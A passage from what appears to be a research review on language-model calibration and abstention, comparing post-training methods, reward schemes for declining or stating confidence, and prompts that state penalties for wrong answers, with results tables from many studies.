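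The contrast shows what a developer competing on accuracy would give up by choosing the more cautious model. It doesn't prove that accuracy scores made o4-mini guess, because the two models differ in many other ways. Kalai and colleagues propose removing the conflict between caution and accuracy scores by stating the penalty for errors in the question itself.

### What post-training does to calibration

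OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 contained an early sign that post-training affects a model's confidence. The report compared the model's confidence with its results on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning. The pretrained model was well calibrated, and reinforcement learning made its calibration worse. The preprint reprints the two charts showing this comparison.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested whether the same happens when models write their own answers. They asked each question 50 times, grouped answers with the same meaning and took the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. They ran over 650 tests on trivia, difficult facts and mathematics, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models, even those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when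 they answered directly, in a word or a sentence. Many of the post-trained models were overconfident.

Nakkiran and colleagues propose an explanation similar to the argument about δ. If a base model put 70% of its probability on answers that were right only 60% of the time, lowering that probability would reduce the training penalty, so pretraining should make that change. This works only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how its answers are likely to be distributed. Base models that worked through mathematics problems step by step, and so could not predict their final answers, were often underconfident. On school mathematics, their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up much less than 100% of the sampled answers.

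Reinforcement learning gives no such protection. Suppose one of a model's possible answers has a 60% chance of being right and another has 40%. The pretraining penalty is lowest on average when the model gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is highest when the model gives the first answer every time. Someone who sampled the model repeatedly would then get the same answer each time, which would suggest 100% confidence, but the answer would be right only 60% of the time.

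A comparison of three versions of one Mistral model fits this account. Calibration was still fairly good after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example replies and uses the same kind of penalty as pretraining. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the preferred reply in each of many pairs, made calibration much worse.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured the change in six newer models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using the probabilities of all four options on multiple-choice questions. The average expected calibration error was 6% for the base models and 19% after post-training, and it rose to 22% when the questions were formatted as a chat. Accuracy improved at both steps. The total increase in calibration error varied widely, from 6% to 11% for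 the 70-billion-parameter Llama and from 6% to 42% for the smallest Gemma.

The chat format also made models more confident in an answer when it appeared to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed the models a question with the same proposed answer, either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. The average difference in confidence was 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for a stated percentage and 27 for labels such as "high". Moving the answer to the user's message improved calibration in every model, usually by a clear margin, and required no training.

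Fine-tuning doesn't always harm calibration. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) tested models that answer questions about images and found that fine-tuning improved their calibration more often than it worsened it. The fine-tuning was supervised, so the result is compatible with the idea that the training penalty matters most.

### Confidence before, during and after reasoning

Reasoning models complicate the picture, because a single answer can involve thousands of tokens and confidence may be useful at some points but not at others. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained three versions of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on the same mathematics problems:

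- Supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions from a stronger model.
- Reinforcement learning with a reward that depended only on the final answer.
- On-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and learns to match the stronger model's probabilities for each token.

They measured confidence by how strongly the model favoured its top choice for the next token over the alternatives. Before the reasoning began, they checked whether this confidence predicted which problems the model would solve. During the reasoning, they used it to abandon unpromising solutions. Afterwards, they compared an ordinary vote among all the solutions with a vote among the 10% that had the highest confidence.

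| Version | Before: AUROC | During: accuracy on AIME 2024 with all tokens, then with 30% | After: accuracy of the full vote, then of the confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.53 | 18.8%, 26.9% | 59.8%, 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.32 | 21.6%, 22.9% | 57.4%, 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.64 | 20.8%, 26.5% | 58.5%, 53.5% |

At the start of its reasoning, the original model's confidence had an AUROC of 0.59. Reinforcement learning lowered this to 0.32, which is worse than chance, so the model tended to be more confident about problems it would fail. Its confidence became informative only after it had committed to an approach, but by the end it was the most useful of the three models' confidence measures. After distillation, the model's confidence was a fair guide at first, but later in the reasoning the model became more confident in wrong solutions than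 in right ones.

These results suggest that training on final answers alone does not simply erase a model's information about its own errors. Reversing the order would turn even the AUROC of 0.32 into 0.68, though an engineer would have to know in advance that the order was backwards. A system that decides before reasoning whether to decline to answer would suit this model poorly, but one that decides afterwards could work quite well.

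However, the evidence comes from only one small model and four sets of mathematics problems, two of which contain just 30 problems each. Li and colleagues also did not test whether the models would decline to answer.

### Do raters prefer confident answers?

Much post-training relies on people's judgements as well as on answer keys. Raters compare pairs of replies, and developers train a reward model to predict which reply a rater would prefer. If raters like confident replies, the chatbot will learn to sound confident.

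Most of the evidence for this is indirect. Leng and colleagues (2025), cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, found that reward models often favour replies expressing high confidence, whether or not they are right. A reward model learns from human raters' choices, so the raters may share this preference, but it could also arise when the model generalises from those choices. Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues studied raters' choices directly in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) and reported a bias against text expressing uncertainty.

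Such a preference is not always a mistake. A hedge makes a correct answer less useful, and a rater who can't check the facts can't tell when the hedge was justified. In studies the preprint cites, training on human preferences also made models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

### The case that the architecture is to blame

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, argue that no change in scoring can cure hallucination, because its cause is the transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. Rewarding a model for abstaining helps only if the model can detect when to abstain, and they think a transformer cannot.

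A transformer learns which tokens tend to occur together. When the training text barely covers the subject of a question, the patterns it has learned are weaker. But a weak pattern might reflect a rare truth, an unusual wording or the absence of any fact, and nothing inside the network separates these cases. The network must still produce a next token, so it produces one that fits the preceding text.

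Rewarding a model for saying "I don't know" during training can make the phrase more common, but on this view the model has only learned another pattern, which it repeats in contexts similar to those where it was rewarded. When a question exposes a new kind of gap in its knowledge, the model will make up a plausible answer.

Some evidence from earlier models fits this argument. The BERT model that Sulem and colleagues tested had learned to decline unanswerable questions on SQuAD 2.0 but failed on simple questions of another kind. When Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to decline rather than make unsupported guesses, it learned much less about declining when a real association led it to a wrong answer.

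Ackermann and Emanuilov also ran an experiment in which they connected a language model to what they call a Licensing Oracle, a separate program that checks proposed answers against a structured database and blocks any that the database doesn't support. On questions about American rivers and about philosophers, no false answer got through.

This shows that an outside check can work well where a reliable database exists, but not that it is the only method that can work. A program that blocks every unsupported answer is almost guaranteed to let no errors through if its database is correct. It can only decline questions that the database doesn't cover.

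GPT-5-mini's results on SimpleQA are difficult to reconcile with the stronger claim that a transformer has no basis for abstaining. An instruction to guess cut the share of questions it declined from 63.2% to 1.5%, with no change to the network. Its choice of which questions to answer was also far from random. Without any mention of scoring, it answered 36.8% of the questions and got 43% of those right. When told to guess, it answered another 61.7% of the questions, but the share of all questions it got right rose by only 5.8 percentage points. If its accuracy on the questions it had already been answering stayed about the same, it got only about 9% of the additional ones right.

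So GPT-5-mini avoided almost ten wrong answers for every right answer it gave up by declining. It may have done this by recognising types of question that are hard for every model, which would fall short of self-knowledge. But statistical clues can be a sound basis for abstaining, as they were for Watson, whose confidence was a weighted combination of them. In the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma, researchers also found internal signals that they could turn up or down to change whether a model declined.

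A weaker version of the objection still holds. More than half of the answers that GPT-5-mini chose to give were wrong, so it could recognise what it did not know only to a limited extent. Better scoring can encourage a model to act on whatever warning signals it has, but some errors, including some of LLaMA's errors of association, produce no such signal. To avoid those, the model needs outside information, which a search engine or a database can often supply. According to the preprint, however, a search sometimes finds no answer, and a test that counts only correct answers will still reward the model for guessing.

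## Training models to decline or to state their confidence

Developers can train a model to guess less by showing it examples of declining, rewarding it for declining when it would otherwise be wrong, or rewarding it for stating an accurate confidence with each answer. In all three cases, the right behaviour depends on which questions that particular model can answer, and this changes during training.

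### Teaching by example

Supervised fine-tuning usually trains a model on examples that answer every question, including questions the model cannot answer, so it also learns to give an answer whether or not it has the information. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, had the model answer every training question once and compared its replies with the answer key. After the correct answer in each training example, they added "I am sure" if the model's reply had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. They then fine-tuned the model on these examples.

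After training, the model answers a question and then completes the phrase "I am". The probability of "sure" contributes to its confidence. A stricter variant replaces the answer in the training examples with "I don't know".

Zhang and colleagues tested models with 3 to 13 billion parameters and scored them by average precision, which is highest when a model is more confident in all its right answers than in any wrong one. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of subjects, the largest model scored 68.9 in subjects it had trained on and 77.4 in new ones, compared with 51.9 and 67.4 after ordinary fine-tuning. The advantage was less consistent on ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, where the 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.6 in new subjects, compared with 78.1 after ordinary fine-tuning.

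The models also declined 87% to 99% of questions that rested on false premises or invented concepts, or had no known answer. With ordinary fine-tuning instead, they declined 1% to 35%. Zhang and colleagues concluded that declining is a "meta-skill" that carries over between tasks. However, this test contained only questions a model should decline, so a model that declined everything would have scored perfectly.

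### Why the labels go stale

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, examined the variant that replaces answers with "I don't know" and found that the trained models far too often declined questions they could have answered. Accuracy fell from 45.1% to 28.6% on a set of trivia questions and from 24.7% to 15.9% on a set of real Google searches, both drops of more than a third in relative terms.

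One cause is that the labels record what the model could answer before the training began. Fine-tuning often makes a model better at using facts it has stored. To measure this, Zhu and colleagues trained LLaMA-3-8B only on questions that it already answered correctly and with high certainty, then tested it again on MMLU. The probability it gave to the right option rose for 69% of the questions where that probability had originally been below 50%. If it rises from 40% to 60% for a question, its training label is still "I don't know", so the model learns to decline a question that it would now probably get right.

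The other cause is that similar questions can receive opposite labels. A model might name the capital of one small country correctly and get its neighbour's wrong, partly by luck. If the model represents the two questions almost identically, training it to answer one and decline the other may lead it to decline both.

Zhu and colleagues used their trial run to clean the data. They removed questions from the "I don't know" group if the model had improved on them, and kept those where its answers were least certain. They then trained the original model on the cleaned examples. This reduced over-abstention, but the labels were still fixed during the final training.

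### Rewarding three outcomes

Reinforcement learning does not need fixed labels, because the model writes new replies throughout training and the rewards depend on what it can answer at the time. If the reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −L for a wrong answer, the model maximises its expected reward by answering only when its probability of being right is above L/(1 + L).

Many of these experiments use the algorithm GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The model writes several replies to the same question, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose it writes eight replies, of which four are wrong and four are "I don't know". If training rewards only right answers, all eight receive the same score, and the model learns nothing from the question. If training instead scores right answers highest, "I don't know" next and wrong answers lowest,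 the abstentions become more likely. When a group contains both right answers and abstentions, the right answers score higher, so the model learns to decline that question less often.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained Llama 3.1 8B this way with a penalty of 1. They used CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with retrieved web documents, and compared several kinds of training:

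| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 5 |
| Supervised, always with an answer | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% | 1 |
| Supervised, with "I don't know" for unknown questions | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% | 15 |
| Reinforcement learning, right or wrong only | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 21 |
| Reinforcement learning, three outcomes | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37 |

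Compared with rewarding only right answers, the three-outcome reward lowered the share of right answers by 3.7 percentage points and the share of wrong ones by 20.1 points. Wei and colleagues also tried rewarding the model for declining questions that it had failed in all of 256 attempts before training. The net score fell from 37 to 33, which they attribute to the model's knowledge changing during training while the list of questions stayed the same.

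A developer can also keep the penalty at 1 and give abstention a reward of a. A model with probability p of being correct then scores higher on average by answering when p − (1 − p) > a, so the threshold is (1 + a)/2. Wei and colleagues tried rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, for thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. The share of questions the model declined to answer rose from 15.4% to 24.0% to 33.7%. A reward of 0 gave the best net score, as one would expect, because the net score also gives 0 for abstaining.

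### What a higher penalty buys

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained separate models with different penalties for wrong answers. One set of experiments used Qwen3-1.7B and "knights and knaves" puzzles, in which each islander either always lies or always tells the truth, and the solver must work out who does which. Without a penalty, about 15% of the model's answers were wrong. Penalties of 1 to 5 reduced this to a few per cent, and the models declined far more of the hard puzzles than of the easy ones.

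With a penalty of 10, the model at first became much too cautious, declining 97% of the easy puzzles after 80 training steps. By step 300, it declined only about 10% of the easy puzzles but still more than 95% of the hard ones. With a penalty of 20, the model ended up declining everything.

Mohamadi and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3.5-4B on difficult problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. The scores in the last three columns are calculated from their results:

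| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score at L = 0 | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% | 89 | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.2% | 88 | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 63 | 60 | 35 |

A penalty of 1 removed almost half the errors and lowered the share of right answers by one percentage point. Raising the penalty to 10 removed another 3.5 points of errors but also 24.7 points of right answers, or about seven right answers lost for each error avoided. This is still worthwhile if an error does as much harm as ten right answers do good, but for a student checking homework, the model would be declining far too many questions.

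One way to recover the lost answers is to ask the most cautious model first and move to a less cautious one each time a model declines. With five models, this gave 90.0% right answers on MATH, using an average of 1.58 queries per question. A vote among 16 answers from the model trained without a penalty gave 91.1%. Because the last of the five models almost never declines, 10% of the final answers were still wrong.

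### The same reward, different results

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, show how much the result depends on the model. They trained Granite-3.3-2B from IBM and Qwen-3-4B on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, adding "I don't know" to the four options. A wrong answer always cost 1 point, and they varied the reward for abstaining:

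| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite: right, wrong, declined | Qwen: right, wrong, declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 44.8%, 48.6%, 6.6% | 65.4%, 27.3%, 7.3% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1%, 50.8%, 0% | 60.6%, 39.3%, 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4%, 46.4%, 7.0% | 60.0%, 33.3%, 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0%, 6.0%, 78.0% | 55.7%, 27.0%, 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0%, 0%, 100% | 48.0%, 10.3%, 41.0% |

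With a reward of 0.3, Granite stopped answering altogether. Qwen lost about one right answer for each error it avoided, which is a worthwhile trade at a threshold of 65%. But with a reward of 0, Qwen got fewer questions right than before training and about as many wrong. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of less than about ten percentage points may be due to chance.

On open-ended problems from MATH, Granite had the opposite problem. It declined only 0.03% of the time before training, so the algorithm had almost no abstentions to reward. Reinforcement learning raised its share of correct answers from 46% to 66%, but the model never learned to decline.

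Jha and colleagues tried to fix this by first teaching the model to say "I don't know" with supervised examples. When they put that label on a random 30% of the questions, the final model got 35% right, got 26% wrong and declined 39%. When they instead labelled the questions the model had got wrong, as R-Tuning does, the figures were 21%, 34% and 44%. They suspect the second method did worse because it labelled too many questions, so the model was already declining about 60% of questions before reinforcement learning began. Both versions had a lower net score than the model that never declined.

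### How a model falls silent

A penalty for wrong answers can make a model score worse by answering every question than by declining them all. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 10, and the model is right 60% of the time, answering 100 questions scores 60 − 400 = −340, while declining them all scores 0. The model would score best by answering only the questions it is more than 91% likely to get right, but learning to answer less often in general is easier than learning which questions to answer.

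Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, analysed why a model that almost never answers may fail to recover. In their simplified mathematical model, every change that the reward makes to the decision is multiplied by P(1 − P), where P is the probability that the model answers a question. This factor is 0.25 when P is 50%, but only about 0.01 when P is 1%. A model that almost never answers is also rarely rewarded on the questions it would have answered correctly.

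Developers often add a second penalty for moving too far from the original model, which should push the new model back towards answering. Che and colleagues proved that the usual form of this penalty is multiplied by the same factor, so its effect fades too. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from a negative number towards zero, which would look like steady improvement to a developer. The proof does not cover an ordinary transformer, but within ten training steps of an experiment, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering questions it could still solve. A model with 7 billion parameters eventually began answering again, as the theory allows.

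GRPO can also change a developer's intended threshold. In its standard form, it subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. In a group of seven abstentions and one wrong answer, the wrong answer gets −2.65 whether the penalty is 9 or 1. A right answer among seven abstentions would get +2.65. When a model rarely answers, it therefore learns as if the penalty were 1, with a threshold of 50% instead of the intended 90%.

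### One model for every threshold

Training a new model for each penalty is expensive, so several groups have tried to train one model that follows a threshold given in the prompt. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, varied the threshold at random during training and set the penalty to match. The model declined about equally often whatever the threshold in the prompt. Mohamadi and colleagues had slightly more success with a single model that declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but its rate of declining varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separately trained models.

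He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced the failure of Wu and colleagues' model to GRPO, which divides the rewards in each group of replies by their standard deviation. Most groups contain only one or two different rewards, and with two, this division removes the effect of the penalty's size. He and colleagues left the division out, but large penalties can then dominate the training, since a threshold of t requires a penalty of t/(1 − t), which is 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%. They therefore multiplied all the rewards for a question by (1 − t)ᵇ, which does not change whether answering or declining is better because it scales both equally. They raised b from 0 to 1 during training, so that the penalties were distinct at first and less disruptive later.

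When the accuracy requested in the prompt rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions that the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model declined rose from about 19% to 49% on average across eight tests. The accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. On a set of obscure factual questions, its accuracy was 38 percentage points below the target on average, almost the same as the 39 points for a model trained only to answer correctly. The training had covered mathematics and questions about supplied passages, but not obscure facts.

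### Rewarding an accurate confidence

The alternative is to have the model answer every question, state its confidence, and leave the decision about which answers to use until later. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to do this with the reward

reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. The second term is the Brier penalty. At a stated confidence of 80%, a right answer scores 0.96 and a wrong one scores −0.64.

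Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right. The expected Brier penalty is (p − q)² + p(1 − p), so the expected reward is

p − (p − q)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (p − q)²

The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence, q, equals the probability that the answer is right, p, and it is then p². The model therefore gains by reporting its confidence honestly and by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another 30%, honest reporting gives expected rewards of 0.36 and 0.09.

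The reward for a right answer and the Brier penalty are both necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could give an absurd answer, state a confidence of 0% and avoid any penalty, while an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right would receive an average penalty of 0.24. Some other proper scoring rules have the same weakness even when the reward for a right answer is included. With the logarithmic penalty, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31, so the absurd answer would still score higher, at 0.

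Wu and colleagues showed that this reward is closely related to the three-outcome one. The three-outcome reward can be rescaled so that a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer −1, and declining 2t − 1, where t is the threshold. If the model answers whenever its stated confidence q is above t, averaging the reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. This is exactly the reward that Damani and colleagues used, so training with it prepares a model for every threshold at once.

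### Results inside and outside the training domain

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the examples, so that the model would often lack information. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six other collections, covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics. ECE is the expected calibration error:

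| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other tests: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a second model that predicts errors | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward for right answers and accurate confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

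Adding the Brier term barely reduced accuracy, and the model's confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones nearly as well on the new tests as on HotpotQA. However, its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.03 on HotpotQA to 0.21 on the new tests, where it also sometimes gave high confidence to several incompatible answers. Training on mathematics instead gave a similar pattern, with an ECE of 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 on other subjects.

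Before stating its confidence, the model wrote a short analysis of what it was unsure about. Without this analysis, its expected calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.09, still far lower than the 0.34 of a model that wrote the analysis but was trained only to answer correctly. The reward therefore contributed much more to calibration than the analysis did.

Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics alone and then tested it on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions. It got only 5.8% right, but training had raised the AUROC of its stated confidence from 0.56 to 0.70 and lowered its calibration error from 0.82 to 0.46. They call calibration a "transferable meta-skill" and point out that an error of 0.46 is about the same as that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger Google model. The rise in AUROC, which means that the model's confidence better separated right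 answers from wrong ones, is stronger evidence of transfer than the calibration error, because a program that stated 50% for every answer would have had an error of only 0.44.

They also trained the model to give a separate confidence for each step of a solution, although the training data showed only whether the final answer was right. Multiplying the steps' confidences gave poor results for individual steps. For example, a wrong solution with ten steps at 80% each has a combined confidence of 11%, which looks reasonable even though every step is overconfident. Using the lowest step confidence worked better, because the model could then give the whole solution a low confidence only by identifying a weak step. On very hard mathematics problems, the AUROC for individual steps rose from 0.62 to 0.79.

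### Comparing the methods

A model that declines too often is easier to correct if it states its confidence, because a developer can lower the threshold for answering without retraining it, whereas a three-outcome reward builds the threshold into the model. Che and colleagues also found that training a model to state its confidence prevents it from declining more and more often, since it still answers and so continues to learn which answers are right.

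Direct comparisons do not clearly favour either method. Mohamadi and colleagues found that their models did about as well as a Brier-trained model when errors carried no penalty, and better when errors were penalised, especially heavily. He and colleagues averaged scores over thresholds from 0% to 90%. Their method scored lower than the Brier-trained model at 4 billion parameters (0.214 against 0.235) and higher at 30 billion (0.261 against 0.236). When the two larger models answered the same share of questions, their error rates were similar.

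Part of the difference at high penalties may come from rounding. The Brier-trained model of He and colleagues stated its confidence only in steps of ten percentage points. A penalty of 10 requires confidence above 91%, so only answers with a stated confidence of 100% would pass. Their own model could respond to changes of a single percentage point in the prompt.

Transfer differs most clearly between supervised and reinforcement learning. After training on CRAG, Wei and colleagues tested their models on school maths problems, of which the original model solved 83.0%. The model trained by supervised learning with "I don't know" labels declined 91.3% and solved 2.4%, while the one trained by reinforcement learning with three outcomes declined 2.7% and solved 84.6%. Supervised training with an answer to every question also cut the share solved, to 16.3%, so the model that declined most problems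 had probably lost much of its ability to solve them, and excessive caution was only part of the cause.

### Own limits or difficult topics

As with P(IK) and probes, a model trained to decline may have learned only which questions are hard for every model, rather than the limits of its own knowledge. Much of the evidence fits both explanations equally well. Mohamadi and colleagues' models declined the logically complex puzzles, which would be hard for any model of that size. Wei and colleagues' model declined 84.5% of a set of questions that almost none of the models in their comparison could answer. A model that declined questions on a list of difficult topics might have produced similar results.

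The transfer results suggest that the models learned more than a list of topics. Wu and colleagues' model was trained only on mathematics, but the training also improved how well its confidence ranked answers about obscure facts. Even so, the model may have learned to recognise general signs of difficulty, such as a request for an exact date.

A stronger test would adapt Kadavath and colleagues' comparison of two similar models with different knowledge by training each model to decline the questions the other gets wrong. If this worked as well as training each model on its own errors, the models would be learning to recognise features of the questions rather than the limits of their own knowledge.

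### Training in released models

AI companies have published few details of how they train their released models to abstain. Meta described one method in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta took passages from the pretraining data, had Llama 3 write a factual question about each one, and sampled several answers. Another copy of the model judged the answers against the passage. When the answers were consistently informative but wrong, Meta trained the model to decline. This resembles R-Tuning, but sampling several answers makes the labels depend less on chance.

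OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (2025) describes how the company used reinforcement learning on tasks that were partly or entirely impossible, rewarding the model for admitting that it could not complete them. If a task is impossible for any model, admitting failure remains the right response however much the model improves.

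## Choosing when to answer: stated penalties and statistical guarantees

A company may use the same model for a trivia game and for questions about drug doses, where a wrong answer can do far more harm. A developer can state the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt and let the model decide whether to answer, or have code outside the model compare its confidence with a threshold. Neither method requires training a separate model for each penalty.

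### Stating the stakes

Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubric" questions, which include the scoring rules for errors and abstentions. In their 75% example, they instruct the model to abstain if its chance of being correct is below 75%, and offer 75% of the credit for abstaining. This is equivalent to an error penalty of 3.

They tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using the 4,326 SimpleQA questions and penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. They also tested a simple check against guessing, in which the model answers twice and then judges whether the answers are consistent. If they are, the system returns the first, and otherwise it declines. When the penalty is zero, the model is told never to abstain, so the check picks the better of the two answers instead.

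The table gives points per 100 questions, first without the check and then with it:

| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Accuracy, told to guess | Penalty of 1, not stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71, 61 | 71, 73 | 43, 52 | 46, 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49, 42 | 50, 51 | 5, 28 | 18, 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49, 36 | 49, 51 | 2, 21 | 22, 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37, 34 | 46, 47 | 7, 14 | 14, 17 |

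When the questions didn't mention scoring, the check lowered each model's accuracy by 3 to 13 points, so a developer competing on accuracy would leave it out. When the scoring was stated, the check improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. Stating the penalty also helped by itself, raising GPT-5's score from 5 to 18 and Grok 4's from 2 to 22 at a penalty of 1.

With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so each would have scored higher by declining every question. A negative score means that more than a quarter of the answers a model gave were wrong at a penalty of 3, and more than a tenth at a penalty of 9. The models declined more often as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. The scores do not show whether the models ignored the threshold or applied it but overestimated their own accuracy.

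Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold. The developer of a medical application could still add one to every prompt.

### Penalties that change almost nothing

Mohamadi and colleagues got a worse result when they told 11 leading models the penalty for a wrong answer, let them abstain and asked them to maximise their score. The questions came from school mathematics, medical exams and GPQA, and the penalties ranged from 1 to 100. Whatever the penalty, the models typically declined less than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong. If a model answers 100 questions and gets 10 wrong, a penalty of 100 gives it a score of 90 − 1,000 = −910. Models trained for reasoning, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, were no more responsive to the penalty than the others.

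Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, also asked ten models to state their confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, the penalty for wrong answers had little effect on how often the models declined or on the confidence they stated. Their confidence was right to stay stable, but their decisions did not follow from it. GPT-5-mini's stated confidence averaged 67%, whereas at a penalty of 10 a model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident. At penalties of 10 or more, only 26% of its decisions matched what its stated confidence implied. Adding an instruction to use this confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

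The models that Kalai and colleagues tested responded more, and the wording may be part of the reason. The instruction from Kalai and colleagues gave the threshold, whereas the other two groups gave the penalty and left the model to work out the threshold. In a small test, however, Kalai and colleagues found that wording the rule as a penalty gave similar scores. The questions also differed. SimpleQA asks for obscure facts, while the other tests mostly require reasoning.

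### Following a threshold or just declining more

Even a model that declines more when given a threshold may be reacting to the mention of abstaining and not to the number. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated these effects in 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Moon used the instruction from Kalai and colleagues with and without one extra line, "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." These are the average shares of 500 factual questions that the models declined:

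| Instruction | No threshold | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 75%, the extra line raised the abstention rate by about 70 percentage points. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% slightly lowered the rate, with or without the line. A model that already declined 93% of questions had little room to decline more, but four other models declined between 38% and 66% with the extra line, and their rates changed almost as little as the threshold rose.

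Individual decisions also broke the rule. If a model's estimate of its own accuracy stays the same, it should never decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one. Moon found that without the extra line, models did this on 13.5% of the questions on average, and the worst model did it on 40%. Even when the prompt stated the probability that a proposed answer was correct, the models barely used the threshold, averaging 0.04 on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (following it exactly).

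Other changes to the prompt affected abstention more than the threshold did. At a threshold of 75%, asking for a reply of a few words cut abstention from 20% to 9%. Replacing the rule with a request to say "I don't know" when appropriate raised abstention to 55%.

Zong, Li and colleagues (*I-CALM*, 2026) tested a prompt for larger commercial models as well. It asks the model for its confidence, states the points for each outcome and lists five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and abstaining earns 0.4, so answering has the higher expected score only when the chance of being right is above 70%. After each abstention, Zong and colleagues made the model guess, to see whether it had been right to decline.

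On PopQA, a question set with many obscure subjects, GPT-5 mini normally answered 97% of the questions, and 53% of its answers were wrong. With the I-CALM prompt, it answered 56%, and 36% of those answers were wrong. It declined 64% of the questions it would have got wrong and 19% of those it would have got right, so its abstentions were far from random. But its 36% error rate was still above the 30% maximum expected of a model that answers only when it has at least a 70% chance of being right.

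The model followed the stated points only loosely. In a version without the principles, about 42% of GPT-5 mini's answers were wrong. That share hardly changed when Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for an error from 1 to 100, which moves the confidence needed to justify answering from 70% to above 99%. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 points cut the share of wrong answers to 29%. With that reward, abstaining earns more points than a right answer, so the model should have declined every question, but it still gave 68% of the right answers it was capable of giving.

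Prompts can therefore make models more cautious, often on roughly the right questions, but stating a threshold is a poor way to control how cautious they are. The evidence is weakest for the newest models. Models abstained more as the stated threshold rose in the experiment by Kalai and colleagues and in the earlier one by Kumaran and colleagues with GPT-4o, but neither group found that models matched the threshold.

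### Setting the threshold outside the model

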